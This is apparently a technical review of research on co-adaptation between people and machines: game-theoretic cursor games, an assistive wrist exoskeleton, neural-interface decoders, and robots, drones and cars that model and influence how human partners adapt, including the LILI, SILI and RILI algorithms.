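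None of the three rules led to the outcomes that would have been better for both players. At h = 0.07 and m = 0.25, for example, the person's cost would be about 0.043 and the machine's about 0.019, both lower than at the Nash, Stackelberg or consistent-conjectures outcomes. Each player was minimising only its own cost, and adaptation alone did not change that.

### How the display changes the outcome

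People in these experiments learned about their costs from a single bar. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the way costs are displayed matters. They used a similar game in which each player could control two numbers, so the person moved the cursor in two dimensions. The machine again adjusted its action by gradient descent, at five rates from 0 to 1. The costs put the Nash equilibrium at −0.25 and the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.25 on both of the person's axes.

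One group of 30 people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a map made of a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, with lighter dots where the cost would be lower. Both groups moved from near the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster. But people with the map stayed closer to Nash overall, and at the middle rate, α = 0.01, their cost rose, while the other group's fell.

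The map gave people more information, and it was accurate, but each dot showed what the cost would be if the machine stayed where it was. Someone who moves towards the lighter dots is therefore following the slope of their cost with m held fixed, which leads to Nash. The map is a fair guide when the machine is slow, but a fast machine reacts as soon as the person moves, and the colours change. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when the machine was slow and went back to watching their actual cost when it was fast.

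The sampling rate may confound the comparison between the two displays, because the circle version ran at 60 samples a second and the map version at 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm indicates, then the same α made it adapt two and a half times slower in the map version, and a slower machine moves people towards the Nash equilibrium whatever the display. At α = 1 the sampling rate should hardly matter, because the machine gives its best response at every update, so that condition offers a fairer comparison.

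Isa and colleagues also found that the machine's cost was lowest when it adapted at a middle rate. This is because the game places the machine's optimum halfway between the two equilibria, so people passed close to it on their way from one to the other. Still, it means that a designer could steer people to some extent just by choosing how fast the machine reacts, without any policy search.

### Sharing a load with a robot

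Moving an object with a partner differs greatly from playing a cursor game with invented costs, because each partner feels what the other is doing and people bring their own costs, chiefly error and effort. Equilibrium ideas still seem to apply to people in physical contact. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs mostly settled on Nash solutions, but individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found the cooperative solutions.

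Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built the game into a robot's controller. Their robot was an exoskeleton for the wrist, carrying a one-kilogram load. The wearer bent the wrist up and down to keep a disk on a moving path shown on a screen, and both the wearer and the robot applied torque to the same joint. The controller assumes that each of them minimises a cost over a short stretch of future movement. Leaving out some minor terms, the two costs are:

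- Person: the sum over time of θ₁ × (position error)² + θ₂ × (velocity error)² + (person's torque)²
- Robot: the sum over time of tracking error + (1 − λ)R × (robot's torque)² + λR × (person's torque)²

The weight θ₁ measures how much the person cares about accuracy relative to effort, and the robot has to estimate it. The constant R sets the scale of the effort terms. The designer chooses λ, the level of assistance. At λ = 0 the robot limits its own effort, and at λ = 1 it puts nearly all the weight on reducing the person's effort.

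At each step the controller tries different pairs of values for θ₁ and θ₂. For each pair, it solves the game and compares the predicted torque and movement with the latest sensor readings. It uses the pair that fits best to compute a Nash equilibrium for the next stretch of movement. It applies only the first command from that solution and then starts again, which is why the method counts as "model predictive" control.

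In the first of three experiments, ten people alternated every minute between taking part and letting the wrist go passive. The estimate of θ₁ responded to what they did, climbing to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropping quickly when they stopped.

The second experiment alternated two-minute trials with the robot's help and one-minute trials without it, for 20 people. With help, they used less torque and less muscle activity and followed the path more accurately. Each person tended to return to about the same θ₁. Differences between people accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance in the plateau values, and variation within the same person accounted for the rest. The correlation between the person's torque and the robot's also rose from the first assisted trial to the last, although tracking accuracy was as good at the start as at the end. Hafs and colleagues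 take this as evidence of co-adaptation. But the experiment compared the robot's help only with no help, so it can't show that a robot needs a game-theoretic model of its wearer. A robot that simply held up the load might have provided some of the same benefit.

In the third experiment, the same 20 people worked with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. As λ increased, the person's torque fell and the robot's rose, while position error barely changed. People kept contributing even when they could have left more to the robot. At the three lower settings, people who worked harder than average at one setting tended to do so at the other two. At λ = 1 this pattern disappeared, and people became more alike and more passive.

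The estimate of θ₁ also fell as λ rose. Hafs and colleagues present this as a success because the designer can shift the equilibrium. But it is also a problem for the model, because if θ₁ were a fixed preference, more help from the robot would change the person's torque but not θ₁. Either people care less about accuracy when the robot does more of the work, or the estimate of θ₁ partly reflects errors in the model. The predicted torque was off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because the model underestimated how much people were doing. Either way, θ₁ describes how a person behaves with this robot at this setting, so the robot should not treat it as constant when λ changes. The second machine in the cursor game went wrong in a similar way.

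All the participants were young adults without known movement impairments. The method's obvious use is in rehabilitation, where it still needs testing with patients whose muscles may resist movement involuntarily.

### Interfaces that learn their users

In a neural interface, an algorithm called a decoder turns signals from the user's brain or muscles into commands, such as the speed of a cursor. The user has to learn which signals work while the decoder learns which commands the signals stand for. Although they share a goal, they can interfere with each other's learning.

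In a toy version, the user turns an intended speed x into a signal of strength E·x, and the decoder turns that signal into a cursor speed of D·E·x. The cursor moves at the intended speed when D·E = 1. If D = 1 and E = 0.5, it moves at half that speed. Either the user can fix this by doubling E or the decoder can fix it by doubling D, but if both do so at once, the cursor moves at twice the intended speed. Both then halve their values and are back where they started.

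More generally, if the user corrects a fraction a of the error in each round and the decoder corrects a fraction b, each round multiplies the error by 1 − a − b, where the error is the logarithm of D·E. The error shrinks only if a + b is between 0 and 2, and it disappears in one round if a + b = 1. If the decoder can predict a, it should therefore set b = 1 − a. If it doesn't account for the user's learning, it will set b = 1 and overshoot.

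Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) applied this reasoning to a much fuller model in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*. They proposed a decoder update that allows for the user's signals changing too, and it improved co-adaptation. Anticipation clearly helped in this case, where both sides had the same goal, but the user was simulated.

Experiments with people have so far concentrated on the decoder's learning rate and cost function. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) treats the user and the decoder as players in a potential game, in which a single function goes down whenever either player lowers its own cost. *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues) reports the same research, with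 tests on 14 people. Participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and contracted their muscles to make a cursor follow a target, according to *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), a report from the researchers' university on the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Tracking improved with practice. The decoder's starting point did not affect performance, but its learning rate did, and Madduri found that the wrong rate could disrupt co-adaptation. This qualifies the first result from the cursor game, where a faster machine was always better for the person. The machine's reaction in that game was a simple copy that people could learn to exploit, whereas users have less to learn from when a decoder keeps changing the meaning of their signals.

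Madduri also varied a penalty on the decoder's "effort", roughly the size of the numbers in its mapping. The penalty changed how much effort users made but not how well they tracked the target. The toy version suggests why. D = 2 with E = 0.5 moves the cursor exactly as well as D = 0.5 with E = 2, but the second pair requires a signal four times as strong. A penalty on large values of D favours the second solution. Similarly, changing λ in the wrist exoskeleton changed how the work was divided between person and machine, while accuracy stayed about the same. In both cases the researchers chose the setting, whereas the third machine in the cursor game searched for it. This kind of control could be useful for rehabilitation. Sam Burden, a senior author of the neural-interface work and of the cursor experiments, told Gillam that an interface might draw out muscle activity that is hard to get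 by instruction.

Measuring what the user has learned is difficult. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, shows that estimates of the user's side, taken while the decoder is in the loop, reflect the joint system and do not uniquely identify how the user has adapted. In the cursor game, for example, a person with an unchanging cost function has, by the formula given earlier, a reaction of 1/3 when the machine's slope is 0, −0.2 when it is 1, and about −0.54 when it is 1.35. An observer who saw only those three reactions might conclude that the person had changed strategy twice, although their goal had stayed the same. One way to check is to freeze the machine from time to time at several fixed values of m and measure the reaction. If it is 1/3 every time, the person's costs probably haven't changed.

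## Explicit models of how a person adapts to a robot

A designer who has a theory of how people adapt can build it into the robot's planner, so the robot has to estimate only a few parameters for each person. Methods that learn latent strategies from data have to learn the whole rule for how a person's strategy changes, so a good theory greatly reduces the amount of interaction data the robot needs. The risk is that the robot will act on the theory even when the theory is wrong.

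### Leading people who are willing to follow

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues) models a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The two can turn the table so that the robot faces the door or faces away from it. It is better for the robot to face the door because its sensor then has a clear view of the exit, but the person doesn't know this. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

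In the bounded-memory adaptation model, a mode is a way of doing the task. When the robot follows a different mode from the person, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The person's memory is bounded in that they consider only the last k steps and take the robot's most frequent mode in those steps as its plan.

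The robot can't observe α, so it starts with five equally likely values and applies Bayes' rule. The robot learns nothing about α from the first disagreement, because the person has not yet seen the robot's plan. If the person then insists, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. If the person switches, it multiplies by α instead.

| Robot's belief | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
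|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Person insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Person insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Person insists, then switches | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

The robot plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which it observes the angle of the table and both agents' recent modes but has to infer the rest of the state (α). As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the robot's goal is worth 1.25, the person's goal is worth 1, and each further round of insisting multiplies the final reward by 0.95. Giving way now earns 1. Insisting once more, and giving way if that fails, earns 0.95 × (1.25p + 1 − p), where p is the mean of the robot's belief about α. This is 1.009 after one refusal, so the robot should insist again, but it falls to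 0.990 after two, so the robot should then give way.

When the person turns the table the wrong way, this robot resists for a while because it predicts that the person may switch direction. A robot that only tracked its partner would help the person keep turning it the wrong way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table in a video. To create a conflict, they told participants that the table already leaned slightly towards the worse position, and they excluded anyone who preferred the robot's goal from the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot. A second worked with a fixed robot that never gave way, so everyone eventually had to follow it. The third used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round so the person can show what they want, and the robot then updates its reward function to match.

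With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57 per cent) switched to the better goal, compared with 6 of 23 (26 per cent) after cross-training (p = 0.036). The result is fragile because the groups are small, and a continuity correction, which statisticians often apply to samples this small, would raise p to about 0.07. The comparison also favours the adaptive robot by design, since cross-training is meant to teach the robot the person's preference, not to change it.

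People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), though they were not significantly more satisfied. Some people who had wanted to turn the table the other way called the fixed robot stubborn. The researchers also tested whether people rated the adaptive robot more than half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than cross-training. They could rule this out for trustworthiness, the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration.

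The robot led about half its partners to the better goal and kept more trust than a robot that forced everyone. It may not have needed a model of adaptability to do this. In this task, its policy amounts to insisting at first and giving way to people who keep refusing. A hand-written rule such as "insist twice, then give way" might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

### When the memory is too short or adaptability changes

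In a pilot study with 30 people and k = 1, the person and the robot sometimes changed modes at the same moment. The person then returned to their original mode. The robot had followed that mode one step earlier, so it interpreted the move as a sign of adaptability and kept insisting. This happened in 23 per cent of cases and greatly annoyed some participants. With k = 3, the robot correctly interpreted the same move as a refusal. But the number of states grows exponentially with k, and a long memory makes the robot slower to detect real changes.

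A more basic weakness is that the model treats α as a fixed trait. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had 43 people do the table task in two parts and reset the robot's belief in between. The researchers expected people who saw the robot give way to trust it more, and so be more willing to follow it later. Trust rose among the participants who had not adapted in the first part, but only 13 per cent of them adapted in the second. These participants had also become more confident that they could complete the task.

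Another 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where one of the two had to change sides. Of those who had not adapted in the first task, 79 per cent did not adapt in the second, and only half of those who had adapted did so again. Adaptability in the first task predicted adaptability in the second, but weakly, explaining about 12 per cent of the variance.

Some of these people may just have been stubborn in both tasks. Others had evidently learned something about the robot. One participant said, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." By giving way, the robot had taught people that refusing works, and its planner could not account for this effect because it treated α as constant. A robot that meets the same people every day could make them steadily less adaptable while recording each encounter as a success. To avoid this, it would need a model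 of what people believe about it, which is a first step towards nested beliefs.

### Showing a person what the robot can do

People can also adapt without copying the robot. Someone who sees a robot arm knock a bin off a table will move the bin out of the way next time, which the robot never did. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues call this partial adaptation and base a model on it in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*.

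In their example, a person and a robot clear a table over several rounds. The robot doesn't know where one of the bins is and will push another bin off the table if it reaches for the nearest bottle. It also can't lift the farthest bottle unless someone empties it first. The person starts out knowing neither fact. The payoff, shared by both, is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Clears cups, moves bin | Clears cups, moves bin, empties bottle |
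|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Take both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot knows the true payoffs and chooses a row. The person then gives what they believe is the best response, which at first is always to clear the cups. After seeing the outcome, they learn the true payoffs of that row with probability α and learn nothing about the other rows. (Here α measures how readily someone learns from what they see, whereas in the table-carrying model it measured willingness to follow.)

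The robot can now either exploit what the person already knows or spend a round revealing what it can and can't do. With α = 0.9 and three rounds, the model gives these expected totals:

- Take both bottles every time: 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56
- Take the nearest bottle every time: 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78
- Stay idle: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6

The robot should therefore start with an action it expects to fail. With only two rounds, the totals are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, and the robot should do nothing. The choice also depends on how readily people learn. Over three rounds, if the robot can't directly see whether the person has learned, revealing is worthwhile only when α is above about 0.63.

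If the robot can see whether the person has learned a row, the best policy is to keep playing the best row they know until the end, once they have learned any. If a better, unfamiliar row were worth teaching later, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it. This makes the policy quick to compute, in time proportional to the number of actions times the number of rounds. Without such feedback, each row can be untried, possibly learned or known, so ten actions give 59,049 states.

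Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one that assumed complete adaptation, meaning that a person who learns anything learns the whole table at once. That robot took the nearest bottle first for the one point, and its model predicted that people would learn about the other bottle too. Sixty people played three rounds each. The partial-adaptation robot earned 42 per cent more when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked them after each round and gave the robot their answers. The difference between the models was statistically significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001).

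The model's main prediction was correct. After seeing the robot take only the nearest bottle, six of the ten people in one group failed to empty the other bottle when it mattered. The details were less accurate. After the first failure, 73 per cent of people learned to empty the bottle, instead of the assumed 90 per cent, and all had learned by the third round. Three of eleven had emptied it in the first round because they had time to spare, with no reason to think the robot needed it.

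The experimenter also helped people learn. When the robot failed, the experimenter told them that its motors had exceeded their torque limits and explained what torque is. The robot could have asked the person to empty the bottle instead of wasting a round, but the study did not test this. The result therefore shows that the kind of learning the robot assumes matters, but it does not establish whether failing on purpose is a good way to teach.

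If people generalise more than the model allows, say by concluding from one dropped bin that the robot is clumsy at everything, a deliberate failure could change their response to rows of the payoff table that the robot didn't intend to affect. If they learn more slowly than the model assumes, the robot gives up early reward to teach them something they don't learn in time. Such mistakes matter less when the interaction is long. In simulations on randomly generated payoff tables, the advantage over the complete-adaptation robot shrank as the number of rounds grew, since people eventually learned the true payoffs with either robot.

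### Teaching a person how the robot moves

Both of these models reduce learning to a jump that happens with some probability. Learning to steer an unfamiliar robot arm is more gradual. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe it as a dynamical system whose state is the person's internal model, θ. This might be the person's estimate of how strongly the arm responds to commands. It changes with what the person observes:

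θₜ₊₁ = f_L(θ₀, everything the person has seen and done so far)

The function f_L resembles the strategy dynamics f, except that θ can change at every moment within an encounter. Of the three models, this one requires the designer to specify the least in advance. The designer specifies what the person is learning about and how it affects their actions, but the robot learns the rule of change from data. Tian and colleagues represent f_L with a transformer and fit it to recordings of people getting used to the robot. They look for the f_L and the starting θ₀ that make the recorded actions most probable, assuming that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs at the time.

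The difficulty is that each new value of θ implies a new best policy for the person, and computing one normally means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They treat the physics as linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x describes the arm's position and u is the command. They treat the person's cost as quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so that Q penalises distance from the target and R penalises effort. The best command is then u = −Kx, with

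K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

where P solves the Riccati equation, P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q. The person's actual commands scatter around −Kx in a normal distribution. Since all of this has an exact formula, the robot can fit f_L by following gradients.

For an arm that moves along one line, with A = Q = R = 1, a person who believes the arm responds fully to commands (B = 1) gives commands of about 0.62 times the distance to the target. A person who knows it responds only half as strongly (B = 0.5) gives commands of about 0.78 times the distance. The robot can infer the belief from the commands and, by repeating this over time, track how the belief changes.

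The robot plans in a Markov decision process whose state combines the arm's position and θ, using f_L to predict how its actions will change θ. Its reward penalises the gap between θ and the truth, as well as changes to the person's command. The arm executes the average of the two agents' commands, so the robot can alter what the person experiences.

In simulations, this robot taught almost as well as one that knew the true f_L, and it usually stopped intervening once the person's model was accurate. The exception was with a simulated person who ignored small errors while learning to steer the arm, where the robot had to keep intervening because the last of the error was never corrected.

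Tian and colleagues then ran a study in which people steered a real robot arm around four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software gave the arm a consistent bias in one of two directions. Twelve people practised without help, to provide data for fitting f_L. Ten others used the arm both with and without active teaching, with a different bias each time so that they couldn't carry over what they had learned. With teaching, people's commands were closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The teaching method the robot found was to exaggerate the bias at first so that people would notice it sooner.

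Participants did not report performing better (p = 0.689) or understanding the robot better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, at about a minute per attempt, were too short for people to feel the difference. Alternatively, people may have learned less than their commands suggested, because the robot was still supplying half of every command during the measurements. A test with the teaching switched off would help to settle this, as would a comparison with a robot that, without any model of learning, always exaggerates the bias for the first few seconds.

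The approach can also misinterpret people's behavior. In the one-line example, suppose a person knows that B = 0.5 but dislikes effort more than the robot assumes, with R = 1.81 instead of 1. Their commands will also be about 0.62 times the distance to the target, with the same scatter. A robot that takes R = 1 as given will infer that this person misunderstands the arm and will try to correct a belief that is already right. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if people have a bias the model leaves out, the transformer compensates for it, and the robot may influence them in unintended ways. Their f_L also describes an average learner, fitted to twelve people with technical backgrounds, and may fail on someone who learns differently.

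### People who learn what to expect from the robot

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) also model a person's willingness to follow the robot, but let it change during the interaction. A person steers a robot across a grid of ice with hidden slippery squares, and the robot can interrupt a move or take control. Either of them may be wrong about where the ice is slippery. The robot estimates how likely the person is to comply using beta distributions, which in effect keep a running count of acceptances and refusals. It then simulates possible continuations to decide whether to step in.

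In data from 25 people, this robot earned higher scores than one with a hand-written rule, and 68 per cent liked working with it most. It also outscored the same planner without a model of the person, but only in simulation, so the human study can't show how much the estimate of compliance contributed. Each person played just two rounds with each robot, which left little time for compliance to change. In an earlier study by the same researchers, with 29 people, teams did best when the robot took control, but most people ranked that robot last, so the score may not be the only thing a robot should optimize.

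The hallway experiment suggested a different change to the model, since people there were learning whether the robot would give way. Sagheb and colleagues build this into a drone that repeatedly crosses paths with a person. The slow-changing variable φ now stands for what the person believes the drone is trying to achieve. The drone adds a bonus to its reward for keeping that belief uncertain:

reward = task reward + λ × (entropy of the person's belief one step ahead)

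Entropy measures uncertainty, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Eleven people crossed paths 25 times with this drone and 25 times with one that always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from people. In the same researchers' driving study, random noise in a car's movements had not preserved the car's influence. The results probably differed because the drone varied the one thing people were trying to predict. But the drone study did not test a drone that always gave way late, so part of the effect may have come from giving way late rather than from unpredictability.

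Being hard to predict can cost a robot people's trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, therefore built an autonomous car that trades the two off as it merges in front of the same driver again and again. Here φ runs from 0, if the driver expects the car to be assertive, to 1, if the driver expects it to give way. A faster variable, z, describes how the driver is currently weighing progress against safety. The car estimates both and plans with two costs, where H is the entropy of φ on a scale from 0 to 1:

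- Influence cost: 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²
- Trust cost: 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

When the driver has no idea what the car will do (φ = 0.5), the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.925. When the driver is certain that the car will give way, the influence cost is 1 and the trust cost is 0. The adaptive version normally minimises the trust cost, but it switches to minimising the influence cost if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7.

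Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, with 20 merges for each version. Trust and comfort are median ratings out of 7:

| Version | Effect on drivers | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | Progressed furthest, and further over time | 5 | 5 |
| Influence only | Held back | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive | Held back about as much (p = 0.811) | 3 | 4 |

Drivers trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence-only car (p = 0.0128), but its trust rating was still below the middle of the scale. Drivers were also significantly less comfortable with it than with the trust-only car. The high p-value for the drivers' progress does not show that the two influential cars were equally effective.

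The design depends on uncertain drivers becoming cautious. Mun and colleagues programmed their simulated drivers to do this, and to become aggressive when they could predict the car. In one simulation, an assertive but predictable car held these drivers back no better than the trust-only car. Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than what the driver expects, but that conclusion depends on how they programmed the drivers. Real drivers might respond to a car they can't predict by testing it or taking another route. A car with this model would then keep making itself harder to predict, even though this no longer made anyone yield.

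## Learned models of a partner's strategy and how it changes

A hand-written model of how people adapt is only as accurate as the designer's theory. A robot can instead learn how its partner's strategy changes from its own record of past encounters, without being told what the strategies are or how one leads to the next. LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, does this by training an encoder, a decoder and a policy at the same time, all of which are neural networks.

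### How LILI works

Xie and colleagues treat each encounter as a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, zᵢ) and reward R(s, zᵢ) depend on a parameter the robot can't see, here the partner's strategy zᵢ.

Because z is hidden, nobody can train a network to predict it by supplying the right answers. The researchers get round this by training the network on the consequences of z:

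1. The encoder takes the record of the last encounter, τᵢ₋₁, and turns it into eight numbers, which serve as the prediction of zᵢ. In principle zᵢ also depends on the previous strategy, but the encoder leaves that out because the record usually reveals it.
2. The decoder takes those eight numbers, together with a state and an action from encounter i, and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. The policy chooses the robot's actions from the current state and the same eight numbers.

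Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τᵢ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of everything that happened in each encounter, given the record of the one before. The decoder can do well only if the eight numbers contain whatever it is about the partner that affects the robot. They needn't describe anything else, so the robot can ignore most of what its partner does.

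The robot trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which another network, the critic, estimates the total future reward of each action. After every encounter, the robot stores a record of it, updates all the networks on random pairs of consecutive stored encounters, and predicts the partner's next strategy.

LILI gives the robot no reward for changing its partner. The robot learns to influence its partner because its critic includes reward from later encounters. In the constructed example of the driver who follows or passes, suppose that γ = 0.95 and the driver is now following. If the critic includes only the present encounter, hard braking is worth 10 and gentle braking 6. If it also includes all later encounters, and the car brakes gently in each of them, a driver who will follow next time is worth 120 and one who will pass is worth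 114. Hard braking leads the driver to pass next time, for a total of 10 + 0.95 × 114 = 118.3. Gentle braking keeps the driver following, for a total of 6 + 0.95 × 120 = 120, so the car brakes gently. It can learn this only if its data include both kinds of braking and what happened after each.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version called "LILI (no influence)", which has the same encoder and decoder but maximises the reward of each encounter separately. Comparing the two versions separates the benefit of predicting a partner from the benefit of influencing one.

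### Simulations and air hockey

In the simplest simulation, the robot is a point that chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the robot ends an encounter inside the circle, and anticlockwise if it ends outside. The robot starts off-centre, so it can reach some positions more quickly than others. The version without influence learned to reach the target accurately wherever the target went. Full LILI learned to stop just short of the target in some encounters and overshoot in others, which kept the target near the robot's starting point. Its final average reward was −0.72, compared with −5.05 for plain SAC and −0.54 for a robot that could see the target.

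LILI still performed well when Xie and colleagues added random noise to the target's steps. Its reward fell only to about −1.7 even when the noise was as large as the average step. But with that much noise, the target still seldom moves more than 35 degrees at a time, so the last encounter still predicts the next one well.

Longer memories were harder. In another test, the target responded to where the robot had ended most of the last N encounters, and the encoder received all N records:

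| Encounters the target remembers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI's final reward | −0.72 | −0.90 | −1.74 | −3.23 | −3.05 | −4.49 |

At N = 11, LILI did little better than SAC, which scored −5.16. Each figure averages only three runs, but the trend is clear. Xie and colleagues expect N to be small for people because human memory and reasoning are limited. LILI presumably couldn't handle a partner who learns by fictitious play and weighs its whole history.

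In the other simulations, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain by influencing the partner. In one, a landing task, the launchpad switched sides every time. LILI learned the pattern, while the methods it was compared with landed correctly about half the time. In a realistic driving simulator, another car moved into whichever lane the robot had last used to pass. LILI eventually passed safely every time, but during training a collision could set off a long run of failures. A collision ended the encounter early, which probably left the encoder too little data to predict the other car's next lane.

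Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, and after every shot it changed its aim to avoid where the blocker had just been. The blocker was the learner. It observed its own position and how far the puck had traveled, but not where the striker was aiming. It earned one point for a block and an extra point for a block on the left, minus a penalty for being far from the puck.

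Random movement blocked 18 per cent of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91 per cent. The striker's shots were spread evenly over the three directions against the version of LILI without influence, but 41 per cent went left, where a block earned the bonus, against full LILI. The maximum was 50 per cent, because the striker never aimed the same way twice in a row.

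The robot's average reward per shot was 1.15 with influence and 1.00 without (both ±0.05). Influence over the striker's aim can explain only about half of this gain, because raising the share of left shots from 33 to 41 per cent adds at most 0.08 points per shot, unless the robot also became better at blocking left shots. The rest presumably came from blocking more shots overall or staying closer to the puck.

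When a human expert took over as striker, the robot used the version of LILI without influence, because full LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed too often against a person's less precise shots. Like the robot striker, the expert aimed away from the last block. After the expert had practised for ten minutes, the robot blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for SAC. A prediction learned from a robot therefore carried over to a person who played by the same rule, but the match provides no evidence that LILI can influence people. The pandemic prevented a planned study with ten or more players.

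### Keeping the partner's strategy stable

To influence a partner well, a robot has to learn how each of the partner's strategies leads to the next and how to respond to each one. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih et al., 2021) proposes making this easier by getting the partner to stop changing strategy. In its example, a volleyball player has a teammate who can't decide whether to go for balls that land between them. Rather than model this indecision, the player can step back every time so that the teammate learns to take those balls.

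Their algorithm, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward:

R_total = (1 − β)R_task + βR_stable

R_stable is the negative of the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies. Distances between lists of continuous numbers were noisy, so in most tasks SILI sorts strategies into categories. R_stable is then 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. The main experiments used a β of 0.5. In one task where Wang, Shih and colleagues varied β, values from 0.4 to 0.8 gave the best results. At lower values the robot did not learn to stabilise its partner, and at higher values it neglected the task.

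The tests of SILI used seven simulated tasks and no human participants. In one task, a speaker tells the robot which of three places to go to, using a code that the robot has to learn. The speaker keeps the code if the robot passes close by and otherwise often picks a new one. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 encounters and then worked out the code. LILI began making it after about 1,250 encounters but soon stopped. LILI's objective does count later encounters, but the detour raises reward only once the robot understands the code and lowers it until then. SILI's extra reward keeps the robot making the detour during that period. SILI even outperformed a robot that could see which code was in use, because that robot still had to learn what the messages meant in each code.

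In each task, the robot could take some action that kept the partner's strategy from changing, but with a real partner there may be no such action. The hockey striker changes direction after every shot, so R_stable would always be −1 and would give the robot no guidance. Wang, Shih and colleagues also state that the stable strategy must be at least as good for the robot in the long run as any other. LILI's circle task doesn't meet this condition, because the best plan there was to keep the target moving back and forth.

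The weight β determines how much task reward the robot will give up when this condition fails. The robot prefers a partner who changes category at every encounter to one who never does only if the task reward with the changing partner is higher by more than β/(1 − β) per time step. This threshold is 1 unit at β = 0.5 and 4 units at β = 0.8.

Human partners change strategy as they get better at a task, so a robot that loses reward whenever its partner's strategy shifts has an incentive to keep a beginner from improving. Wang, Shih and colleagues found it effective to lower β over the course of training. This would reduce the incentive in the long run, but not at the start, when people learn fastest.

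A robot can also judge changes in its partner's policy by the policy they eventually lead to. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods influence only the policies other agents pass through while learning. Their method maximises the robot's average reward under the policies that the other agents eventually converge to. It therefore favours a stable partner only when the partner settles on a policy that gives the robot a good average reward. On a range of benchmark tasks, it performed better over the long term than earlier methods.

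### Partners who react by different rules

LILI and SILI both learn a single rule of reaction, f, and apply it to everyone. But one driver may respond to hard braking by keeping back and another by overtaking, and the same driver may do each at different times. RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) allows for many rules. The version in Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, adds a second hidden description, p, of the rule the partner is currently using. It works as follows:

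1. A strategy encoder summarises each past encounter as a strategy z.
2. A dynamics encoder reads the last four strategies and estimates p.
3. A predictor combines p with the latest strategy and encounter to give the next strategy, along with a measure of its own uncertainty.
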